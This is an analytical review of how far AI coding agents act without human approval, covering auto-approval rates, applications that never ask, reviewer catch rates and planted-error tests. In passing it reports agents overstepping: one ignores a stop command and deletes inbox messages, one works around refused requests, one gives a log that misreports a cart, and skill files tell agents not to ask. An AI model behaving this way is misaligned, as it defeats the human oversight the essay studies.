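The overall share of unapproved actions could fall even if every user grows more permissive with experience. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The average is 30%. If more newcomers join and raise new users' share of sessions to three quarters, the average drops to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Something similar may have happened during the study, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

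The curve may not describe individual users well either. Only about five months passed between September 19 and the study's publication, so anyone who reached 750 sessions ran about five a day or more. These people are unusual, and some may have auto-approved from their first week. People who disliked working with an agent presumably left long before session 750. To separate learning from selection, a researcher would have to follow the same users from their first session, or at least compare the early sessions of those who stayed and those who left.

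Later figures from Anthropic cover June 2026, before the default changed. By then 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had made always-allow rules for shell commands, and 62% had used either bypass mode or the "don't ask again" answer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That share can't be compared directly with the 20% and 40% from February, because saved rules can also let a session run without manual approval, and a user who starts in bypass mode can leave it. The June figures show that switching off prompts was common before any vendor did it by default, but not how fast the practice grew.

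Some organisations have moved almost entirely to letting agents act without prior approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. At Adobe, a team that maintains pricing pages for more than 90 countries runs its agents in auto mode, and engineers review the finished code changes, which at least partly replaces prior approval. Anthropic picked these customers as success stories, so they don't show what a typical company does.

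Researchers repeating the February study would have to decide whether approval by a classifier counts as full auto-approval, because a user's first session now starts in auto mode. If it does count, the full auto-approval rate among new users would jump from about 20% to nearly 100%. If it doesn't, the rate might appear to fall as people move from bypass mode to auto mode. Reporting the classifier's approvals separately would avoid both distortions.

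### Tool calls through the API

The other half of the February study covers agents that Anthropic's customers built. Claude rated a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. It judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. It judged 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible.

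Human involvement was lower for harder work. For tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some visible human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who approve less. The company couldn't check the second explanation because it can't see how long an API customer's users have been using an agent.

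The figures on human involvement are upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, it was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes rated a call as involving a human when none was. An agent that moderates a forum, for example, processes messages that humans wrote, and Claude could mistake the writer of such a message for someone steering the agent. If ten of every 73 calls rated as involving a human were errors of this kind, the true share would be 63% rather than 73%. The researchers don't publish a corrected figure in their main results, and if the errors are more frequent on one kind of task than another, the gap between 87% and 67% is also wrong.

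Prior approval must be rarer than 73% for a second reason: a human can be "in the loop in some way" without approving the action in question. For example, a developer who asks for a bug fix and then goes to lunch has some involvement in everything the agent does that hour, but hasn't approved each action.

Anthropic acknowledges that some human oversight may exist outside the context it can observe. For example, a customer's software might show each payment to an employee after the model requests it and before the money moves, and the text Anthropic sees might not reveal this. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in that context, and the actual involvement for a particular customer could be higher.

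Calls that scored high on both risk and autonomy were rare, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. The most autonomous groups of calls included sending meeting reminders and watching an inbox for urgent messages, both with an average risk below 2 out of 10. This roughly matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that agents will act most freely where mistakes do little harm. But the sample comes from one company at one point in time, and it can't show whether these agents had to demonstrate reliability before they received that freedom.

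### Applications that never ask

Source code provides evidence from beyond one vendor's products. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools. The standard specifies how an application and a tool exchange messages, but not whether anyone must approve a tool call, so each developer decides whether to require approval.

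The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks), and ended up with 1,723 applications. They read 50 of these to develop their categories, then had a language model classify the rest from each project's most relevant files. An application counted as requiring approval only if its code clearly stopped a tool call until the user allowed or refused it. In a random check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

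Only 37.2% of the applications had an approval step. In the other 62.8%, the model could run any tool that was switched on without approval. Most applications had other controls, with 77.2% letting the user choose in advance which tools or servers were active and 90.8% keeping logs. The most common combination, at 40.0%, was a log and a list of permitted tools with no approval step, while 20.0% of applications had neither a list nor an approval step.

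Whether an agent needs approval before it acts can depend on a few lines of code. In the chat program NextChat, the function that receives the model's request writes a line to the log and runs the tool. ChatMCP, a similar program, first opens a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

These percentages count applications, not tool calls. A hobby project with a dozen stars counts as much as a program with a million users, and about a fifth of the sample consists of tools for building or testing AI systems, where a missing approval step may not matter much. An approval step in the code also doesn't prove that people use it. For example, 5ire lets users choose to always approve a tool, after which the tool runs without prompting them. However, the classifier was given at most 20 files per project for this question, so it may have missed some approval steps.

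The finding that 62.8% of applications never ask for approval before acting is compatible with Anthropic's finding that 73% of API calls had a human in the loop. If someone types a question into NextChat and the model uses a tool to look up the answer, a human is involved but nobody approved the lookup. The study of applications is more relevant to prior approval, though it can't show how many actions are affected.

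Both kinds of evidence concern what the program enforces. Instructions to the model separately influence what the agent tries to do, but they don't change what the program allows, as Anthropic explains for Claude Code. Shared instruction files can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found a line that loosens human oversight in about one in seventeen of 1.53 million such files. A measure based on settings alone will therefore miss some of the authority people have delegated.

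## Whether human approval is real

Approval is effective only if the person approving would notice and stop a bad action, and a log of clicks can't show whether they would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That rate is consistent with both careful review and users approving prompts without reading them.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

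Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them bad, and two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, each approve 93% of the proposals. Ruth reads every request and refuses 70, including all 20 bad ones. Omar refuses 70 at random, so on average he stops 1.4 bad actions and lets the other 18.6 through.

Ruth rejects every bad action, but she also rejects 50 good ones. Of the actions Omar accepts, 2% are bad, the same share as before his review.

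More generally, let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses (the catch rate), and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − [b·c + (1 − b)·f]

Suppose Ruth and Omar each approve 93% of an AI's proposals, and 2% of the proposals are bad. Ruth rejects all the bad proposals and 5.1% of the good ones, while Omar rejects 7% of both. Effective approval requires rejecting a large share of the bad proposals, but readers can't work out that share from the approval rate alone, because the rate also depends on how many proposals are bad and how many good ones are rejected. Even if readers knew that 2% were bad, a 93% approval rate would be compatible with catching anywhere from none to all of them, with between 5.1% and 7.1% of good proposals rejected.

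Changes in the approval rate are ambiguous too. Ruth's rate would rise to 98% if she became a better reviewer and stopped refusing good actions, but Omar could reach 98% by refusing only 20 actions at random. The rate would also rise if the agent proposed fewer bad actions. So the 97% that Anthropic later cited for Claude Code doesn't show that users had become less careful.

### Why people approve bad actions

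*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on human oversight and describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This bias can affect even the first prompt someone sees. Habituation develops as people see the same prompt many times and respond to it less and less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call the resulting approval fatigue a core vulnerability. People may also read a request, have doubts and approve it anyway because the work is due. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

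Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval prompt matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

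The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on bad requests. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a case where only 2% of requests are bad, as in the example of Ruth and Omar.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Approval rate if 2% were bad |
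|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 90.9% |
| Description and exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 89.1% |
| Inputs, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 86.4% |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 84.6% |

With the short description, people would approve about 91% of all requests, close to the Claude Code figure, and would let through 11 of the 20 bad ones. Stating the consequence would lower the approval rate by about six percentage points, but nine tenths of that drop would come from people refusing more good requests. When bad requests are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse good ones.

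Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence was 7.9 points after adjustment, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40%) and 94% of the required ones. Some of those 96 approvals may have been real consent, since people can welcome help they didn't request. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action the figure falls to 32%, but 12 people also let the assistant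 read their private messages.

Asking less often didn't make people more selective. In another group, a model handled eight of the eighteen actions and people were prompted about the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions. They approved those seven 46% of the time. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to produce much habituation, so reducing prompts may still help over months of use.

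In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They were reviewing finished code rather than approving actions in advance, but as with approval, they had to notice a problem that nothing on the screen pointed out.

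Programmers caught 12 of 24 such hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that alertness fades very quickly. Over the whole experiment, having already seen a visible failure made almost no difference to how often programmers caught hidden defects.

Bad actions were probably far more common in these experiments than they are at work. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's, and four of every six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study involved faulty code. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when bad requests are rare. If they are right, catch rates at work would be lower than in the experiments. But participants didn't have their own money or files at risk,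 and people may check more carefully when they do.

### Measures that could tell Ruth from Omar

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes evidence a bank could collect to show that approvals are substantive. This includes the time taken per approval, how often reviewers edit or refuse a proposal, whether the screen showed the affected resource and the consequences, the quality of a sample of past reviews, and tests with planted errors.

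Review time is easy to log but hard to interpret. A developer who recognises a routine test command can correctly approve it in a second, and a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the consequence stated were faster than those who had to read a full log, and they approved no more bad requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when requests become more complex. These patterns are more informative than a fixed minimum review time, though growing expertise can also make someone faster.

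An edit shows that the reviewer read at least part of the proposal, but they might still correct the greeting in an email and miss that the email is addressed to the wrong customer. Edits also become rarer as the agent improves, and some approval prompts offer only "yes" or "no".

The refusal rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, since Ruth and Omar both refuse 7% of requests. A refusal also may not stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

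An auditor doesn't need to observe the reviewer to check whether the approval prompt showed an action's consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31. One example is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who sees only that command can't give effective approval, however carefully they read it.

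Showing a person the consequences of an action doesn't prove that the person read them or that the description was accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who added two side dishes to a pizza order that an agent was placing. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

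To measure sampled review quality, a second person re-examines some past approvals. If that person checked 50 of Omar's approvals, they would find one bad action on average. But about 36% of such samples would contain none, which would make him look as careful as Ruth. The second reviewer may also miss the same things as the first.

Reviewers' impressions are poor evidence of whether their approval is real. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Participants in all of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test with 12 people, a new display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

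### Planted errors

The most direct way to estimate the catch rate is to insert bad proposals and count how many the reviewer refuses. In the financial services draft, these proposals are materially wrong but harmless, because the system blocks them even if the reviewer approves them. At the online shop in the earlier examples, a test proposal could be to refund the wrong customer, with the refund blocked before it reaches the payment system.

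If a company plants ten errors, Ruth would be expected to catch all ten and Omar 0.7 on average. Detecting smaller differences between reviewers takes more tests. For a reviewer who catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 44% to 97%. For one who catches 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. But few reviewers see enough requests for a company to hide 100 errors among them without making bad requests unusually common. That may make reviewers more alert than in normal work.

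A high score also applies only to the kinds of errors the company planted. A reviewer who always spots a refund with an extra zero may miss that a file was built from confidential data several steps earlier. When Hossain and colleagues stated the consequence, participants still approved 7 of 30 bad requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, the same number as with the ordinary log.

Mitchell and colleagues list two objections to monitoring reviewers. The first is that it is workplace surveillance, and managers could reuse the data to judge staff. The second is that, under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. If a bank required ten seconds per approval, Omar could wait ten seconds and click. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat on, since the simplest way to catch them is to read the requests. But a nervous reviewer could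 also pass by refusing nearly everything, so a company would need to report the share of good requests refused as well as the share of planted errors caught.

### Whether the power to intervene is enough

Anthropic, like Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that approving every action is the wrong standard. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Omar's 930 approvals protect nobody, and a colleague who approved nothing in advance but watched the agent closely and stopped it when needed would provide better oversight. The objection is therefore right about any rule that a person can satisfy just by clicking "approve".

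To show that people can intervene, companies would need to plant errors while agents work unsupervised and report how many of the errors people caught before the action took effect, or early enough to reverse it. Data on how often users interrupt agents can't show this because an interruption rate, like a refusal rate, doesn't measure how many bad actions nobody stopped.

Measuring whether human approval is real also requires measuring delays. For agents that hand control to a person when they run into trouble, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If an agent keeps making a tool call every five seconds while the person takes two minutes to understand the problem, it makes 24 more calls before anyone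 stops it. A developer can probably revert those calls if they were file edits, but a shop may not be able to recover the money if they were refunds.

The stop command also has to work. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

People also need the skill to recognise when to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. She called this an "irony of automation", and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and catching hidden defects. Programming skill did matter. The six beginners caught 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups are small. If this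 holds more widely, long experience of running agents is weak evidence that someone can supervise them.

Intervention is least useful for actions that are quick and irreversible. An agent that has decided to email a customer may send the message within a second, so someone watching would have to read it and stop the agent in that time. An approval prompt makes the agent wait until the person has read the email.

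## How long agents run without a human check

A supervisor can step in only when they look at what the agent is doing. Unsupervised run length is how long an agent works between human inputs, counted in minutes or actions. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks for the sales tax change, goes to a meeting and returns 40 minutes later, after the agent has made 80 tool calls. The run was 40 minutes or 80 actions long. The minutes measure how long a mistake could go unnoticed, and the actions measure how much the agent could do in that time.

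The time between effective human checks can be much longer than the measured run, because human input is not always a check. For example, a developer who types "continue" without reading anything ends one run and starts another.

### Turn durations in Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, the median length of a Claude Code turn was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

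It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads the figures as a dip followed by a rebound when the model Opus 4.6 came out.

Anthropic doesn't list permission prompts among the things that end a turn, so a 45-minute turn might include several approvals and the time the agent spent waiting for them.

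Two later datasets also show that typical runs are short and a few are much longer. The first is Jellyfish Research's Claude Code telemetry. The second, described in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), contains Claude Code and Codex logs from 43 developers. The project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, gives timings for a larger version of the data.

| Source | Unit | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
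|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 to January 2026 | Turn | About 45 s | Not given here | Under 25 min, rising to over 45 min |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | Turn | 1 min | 27 min | 94 min |
| SyFI, 2025–2026 | Request | 26 s | 37 min | Not given here |

Jellyfish's 94-minute figure isn't evidence that long runs doubled again after January, because Jellyfish has different users and includes idle gaps in its durations. It also counts in whole minutes and adds one minute to each turn, so its median of one minute is the shortest duration it can record.

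### One turn in a thousand

A developer who starts 30 turns a day would have a turn in the top 0.1% about once every seven weeks. Anthropic's trend is evidence that some people let an agent work for 45 minutes and that the longest runs grew quickly. It isn't evidence that the typical run got longer, and it doesn't show whether the long runs came from a few enthusiasts or thousands of occasional users.

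The stable median turn length doesn't show that individual users avoided longer turns, since short turns by a growing number of newcomers could offset longer ones among established users.

A percentile can also fall while the number of long runs rises. If users start a million turns in a month and 0.1% exceed 45 minutes, there are 1,000 long runs. If they start two million the next month and 0.08% exceed 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile falls but there are 1,600 long runs. Anyone worried about accidents would want the number of long runs as well as the percentile.

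Some long runs involve very little work by the agent. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. In SyFI's data, tools account for 61% of the time an average request takes, and the model's output for 38%. Zhu and colleagues found that 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but those calls made up 85% of all tool time.

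### Runs counted in actions

Counting actions avoids the problem of waiting time. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, an agent made 10.8 tool calls per request on average, but the median was 2. One request in ten led to 30 or more calls, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more. The developers in the study included the researchers themselves, so these figures may not describe other users.

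To count actions between human inputs, a researcher has to know which inputs came from a human. Programs that run agents also send the model automatic reminders, instructions and scheduled wake-up messages, which appear in the logs as user inputs. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that people wrote only 74.8% of the "user" inputs in Claude Code sessions and 30.8% of those in sessions with OpenClaw, another agent. An average OpenClaw session had 22.2 tool calls and 10.7 inputs, or about two calls per input. Only 3.3 of those inputs came from a person, so there were nearly seven calls per human input.

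Anthropic compared its own employees' use of Claude Code in February and August 2025, using 200,000 transcripts. On average, the longest chain of consecutive tool calls in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became harder, rising from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, which may explain part of the increase in chain length.

Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, a change in the same direction as the earlier series. The two sets of figures don't form a single series, because the earlier one already stood at 4.1 human turns in August, so the two studies must have counted different things. Run length also depends on how much work each session contained. On average, 5.4 interventions divide a session into 6.4 stretches, and 3.3 divide it into 4.3. The average stretch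 therefore grew by about half if sessions contained the same number of actions in both months, but grew less or not at all if sessions became shorter.

Agents that companies built into their own operations had much tighter limits, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agent developers from July to October 2025. Among 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably more steps.

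The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict automated checks. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A "step" may contain more than one tool call.

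### Actions per human check

Run length alone can mislead when people use faster models or several agents. A more useful figure is how many actions agents take for each time a person checks on them:

actions per human check = agents × actions per minute × minutes between checks

An agent that takes 2 actions a minute for 40 minutes takes 80 actions. Four agents working at the same speed for 20 minutes take 160 in total, although each run is half as long. Two actions a minute is a realistic speed, since Zhu and colleagues report averages of 10.8 calls in 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 calls a minute.

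The figure of 160 assumes that the developer checks all four agents together. If the developer checks one agent every five minutes in rotation, each check covers 40 actions. The developer then has to make four checks in 20 minutes and recall a different task each time, so 40 actions per check may not be safer than 80.

A faster model shortens runs without reducing the agent's authority. If the single agent worked twice as fast, it would take the same 80 actions in 20 minutes instead of 40, and autonomy measured by turn duration would fall by half. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and mentions a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If the model's output takes up 38% of the running time, as in SyFI's data, fast mode would cut a 40-minute run to about 31 minutes with the same number of actions.

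Runs can also get longer without people giving the agent wider permission. In the experiments in *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude worked for about 17 to 27 minutes when it had no tests to check its program against, and for 65 to 221 minutes when it did. The extra time came from repeated attempts to pass the tests, which Claude ran between 35 and 114 times.

Most people outside AI companies do not seem to run agents in parallel. Buteau, in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, summarises an OpenAI study of Codex use in June 2026. During the study week, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never ran more than one session at a time. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% kept to one workflow at a time, and 28.6% managed five or more agents at once.

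Running many agents at once can be rare, even at an AI research organisation such as METR. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) covers seven of its technical staff. The heaviest user averaged 2.74 agents at once, including sub-agents, and the other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57. If each agent took 2 actions a minute and a human checked every 40 minutes, 2.74 agents would take about 219 actions between checks.

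Total running time is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many agents ran at once or how often the employee checked on them. The median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on June 11, while the 99th percentile was 71 hours in a day. Vaughan (2026), in *OpenAI shift to agentic AI*, notes that 71 hours is roughly three agents running around the clock, and that the figure had risen 88% since April 7. But nine agents running through an eight-hour working day would produce about the same total.

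The evidence on "overnight" agents has a similar gap. In *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, Gupta (2026) reports that the share of merged pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) with signs of full AI authorship rose from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. The data come from Greptile, the code review company he co-founded, and he looked for signs such as a bot listed as author or a footer that Claude adds. The footer is the same whether the developer watched the agent work or was asleep, so the rise shows that agents write more code but not that they run unchecked for longer.

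### The deployment overhang

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If capability were the only constraint, their length would have jumped at each model release. Anthropic concludes that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. This seems plausible, but the curve is a seven-day average and users don't all switch models on the same day, so even a real jump would look gradual. Jellyfish separated its data by model and saw the 99.9th percentile spike above 150 minutes after Opus 4.7 came out, then settle near 90.

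A second argument is that Anthropic's employees intervened less while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, they still intervened 3.3 times per session, so some of those successes may depend on their corrections. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this problem "masking" and recommends basing an agent's authority on its uncorrected results. Anthropic's figures don't separate corrected successes from uncorrected ones.

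Anthropic also compares its turn durations with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. If the agent worked about seven times as fast as a person, it could do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, which would explain the gap.

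Anthropic warns that the two metrics aren't directly comparable, and says in a note that it does not try to reason across them. METR's test also involves no human interaction or real consequences. Yet Anthropic says in its main text that the measurements together suggest people grant models less latitude than the models can handle. Most of the support for that inference is lost because, as Anthropic rightly warns, the metrics aren't directly comparable.

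Others make the same mistake more openly, treating the time a task would take a person as the time an agent runs. Jellyfish extends METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to "run for as long as 4 hours" by the end of 2026. Under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 over 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person more than an hour. This figure is also based on human time, and Vaughan adds that the estimates come from a model whose accuracy the study doesn't report.

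Even with a common unit, a 50% success rate is a low standard for leaving an agent alone. Suppose the risk of failure is constant over the length of a task, and let h be the 50% horizon. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/h)

If the risk of failure is constant and h is five hours, the agent reaches 90% success only on tasks that take a human about 46 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. *On economics of A S I agents* describes a reanalysis by Hamilton in which the risk falls as the task goes on, and t/h is raised to a power of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. At a power of 0.6, the 90% length drops to 13 minutes and the 99% length to about 16 seconds, although the chance of finishing a ten-hour task rises from 25% to 35%. The constant-risk and falling-risk models fit the available data about equally well, so a 50% horizon is weak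 evidence about how long a task people can safely hand over.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they limited their agents partly because of concerns about reliability. Several restricted agents to reading data or suggesting actions for an expert to carry out, and some released agents first to their own employees, where mistakes would do less harm. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that systems must prove themselves where less is at stake. A short run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are underusing the agent. A developer can let an agent attempt a bug fix that fails half the time, because the tests catch the failures and the fix is easy to retry. An insurer can't do the same with treatment approvals, because the team interviewed might learn of an error only through a financial loss or a delay for the patient.

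## Who makes the decisions within a task

An agent can take a thousand actions to carry out one human choice. If the developer at the online shop tells an agent to rename a field from "vat" to "sales_tax" everywhere in the code, the agent may make hundreds of edits, but the developer has already made almost all the decisions that matter. In another session, the agent might add a single line that fetches tax rates from an outside company. That one edit determines which company the shop relies on for its tax rates, and perhaps how much it pays.

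The decision share is the fraction of a task's decisions that the agent makes rather than the person. To calculate it, a researcher has to list the decisions and attribute each one to the agent or the person.

### Planning and execution

In a June 2026 study, Anthropic used a language model to identify who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run).

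The two figures should not be merged, because the result would depend on how finely the model divides the execution work into decisions. Suppose the user makes 7 of 10 planning decisions and 8 of 40 execution decisions in a session. The agent's overall share is 35 out of 50, or 70%. If the model had grouped the same execution work into 10 larger decisions, of which the user made 2, the agent's share would be 11 out of 20, or 55%.

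Claude averaged about ten actions per prompt overall, and about 16 in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions. Even in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, it averaged about eight. Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in about one in 2,300.

People who make the important decisions themselves can still set off long chains of agent actions. Prompts from novices led to about five actions each, and prompts from experts led to about 12. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but says exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce. The agent may take many steps to write that script, but the accountant has made the decisions that determine whether the books are right.

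### Large choices within execution

Each decision in a category counts equally, but some execution decisions have large consequences. For example, Anthropic classifies the choice of programming language as execution. If the agent writes the shop's billing program in a language that none of its staff know, that choice may affect the shop for years.

The website Amplifying tested how Claude Code makes such choices by giving it 100 open-ended prompts in four new projects. Three Claude models had the same top pick in 18 of 20 tool categories. For automatically testing and releasing code, 94% of the picks were GitHub Actions, a service owned by Microsoft. A user who accepts the suggestion without much thought has let the agent choose a supplier, and if many users do so, the agent's preferences could affect whole markets. The decision share would give this choice no more weight than the choice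 of a file name.

People also hold whoever chose the means responsible. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. Participants assigned more blame to the party that did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI. The hacker both chose the method and carried it out, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, but it is still a reason not to treat "how" decisions as minor.

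### Decisions missing from the list

A classifier can only attribute decisions that it detects. If an agent rounds sales tax on each item instead of on the whole order and never mentions it, the developer won't know there was a decision to make, and the classifier may miss it too. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) argues that developers cede important design decisions to agents, often without realising it. Its prototype has the agent ask design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each answer into tests of the code.

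In *Atlas* (2026), people who ran agents on complex research tasks reported that their written plans had not fully specified the choices the agents later made. One asked the agent for a map of the session with clickable decision points. The agent makes most unlisted choices of this kind, so the study probably understates the agent's share of decisions.

The study also leaves out decisions that people make before a session starts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. A session transcript may never show these choices, and leaving them out understates the share of decisions that people make.

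The data also lack sessions that run through other companies' code editors, and Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, in which a program sends Claude Code a single prompt and nobody converses with it. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. If it made up 30% of all sessions and people made 40% of the planning decisions in those sessions, the human share of planning decisions would fall from 70% to 61%. The share might not fall at all if the people who write these programs put detailed plans into their prompts.

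Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the attributions, so one Anthropic model judged how much another had decided. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but that could mean as little as 51%, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a reliable standard. The gap between 70% and 20% is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it, but a change of a few percentage points would be hard to trust.

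### Three plans and one choice

Suppose the agent studies the sales tax problem and offers three plans, and the developer picks the second. A classifier that has to name either the user or Claude as the decision-maker would probably name the user, who made the final choice, even though the agent decided which plans the developer saw. If there were 50 workable plans, the agent ruled out 47 and the developer ruled out two.

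One way to divide the credit is to count how many times each of them halved the number of options. Narrowing n options to m takes log₂(n/m) halvings:

agent: log₂(50/3) ≈ 4.1

developer: log₂(3/1) ≈ 1.6

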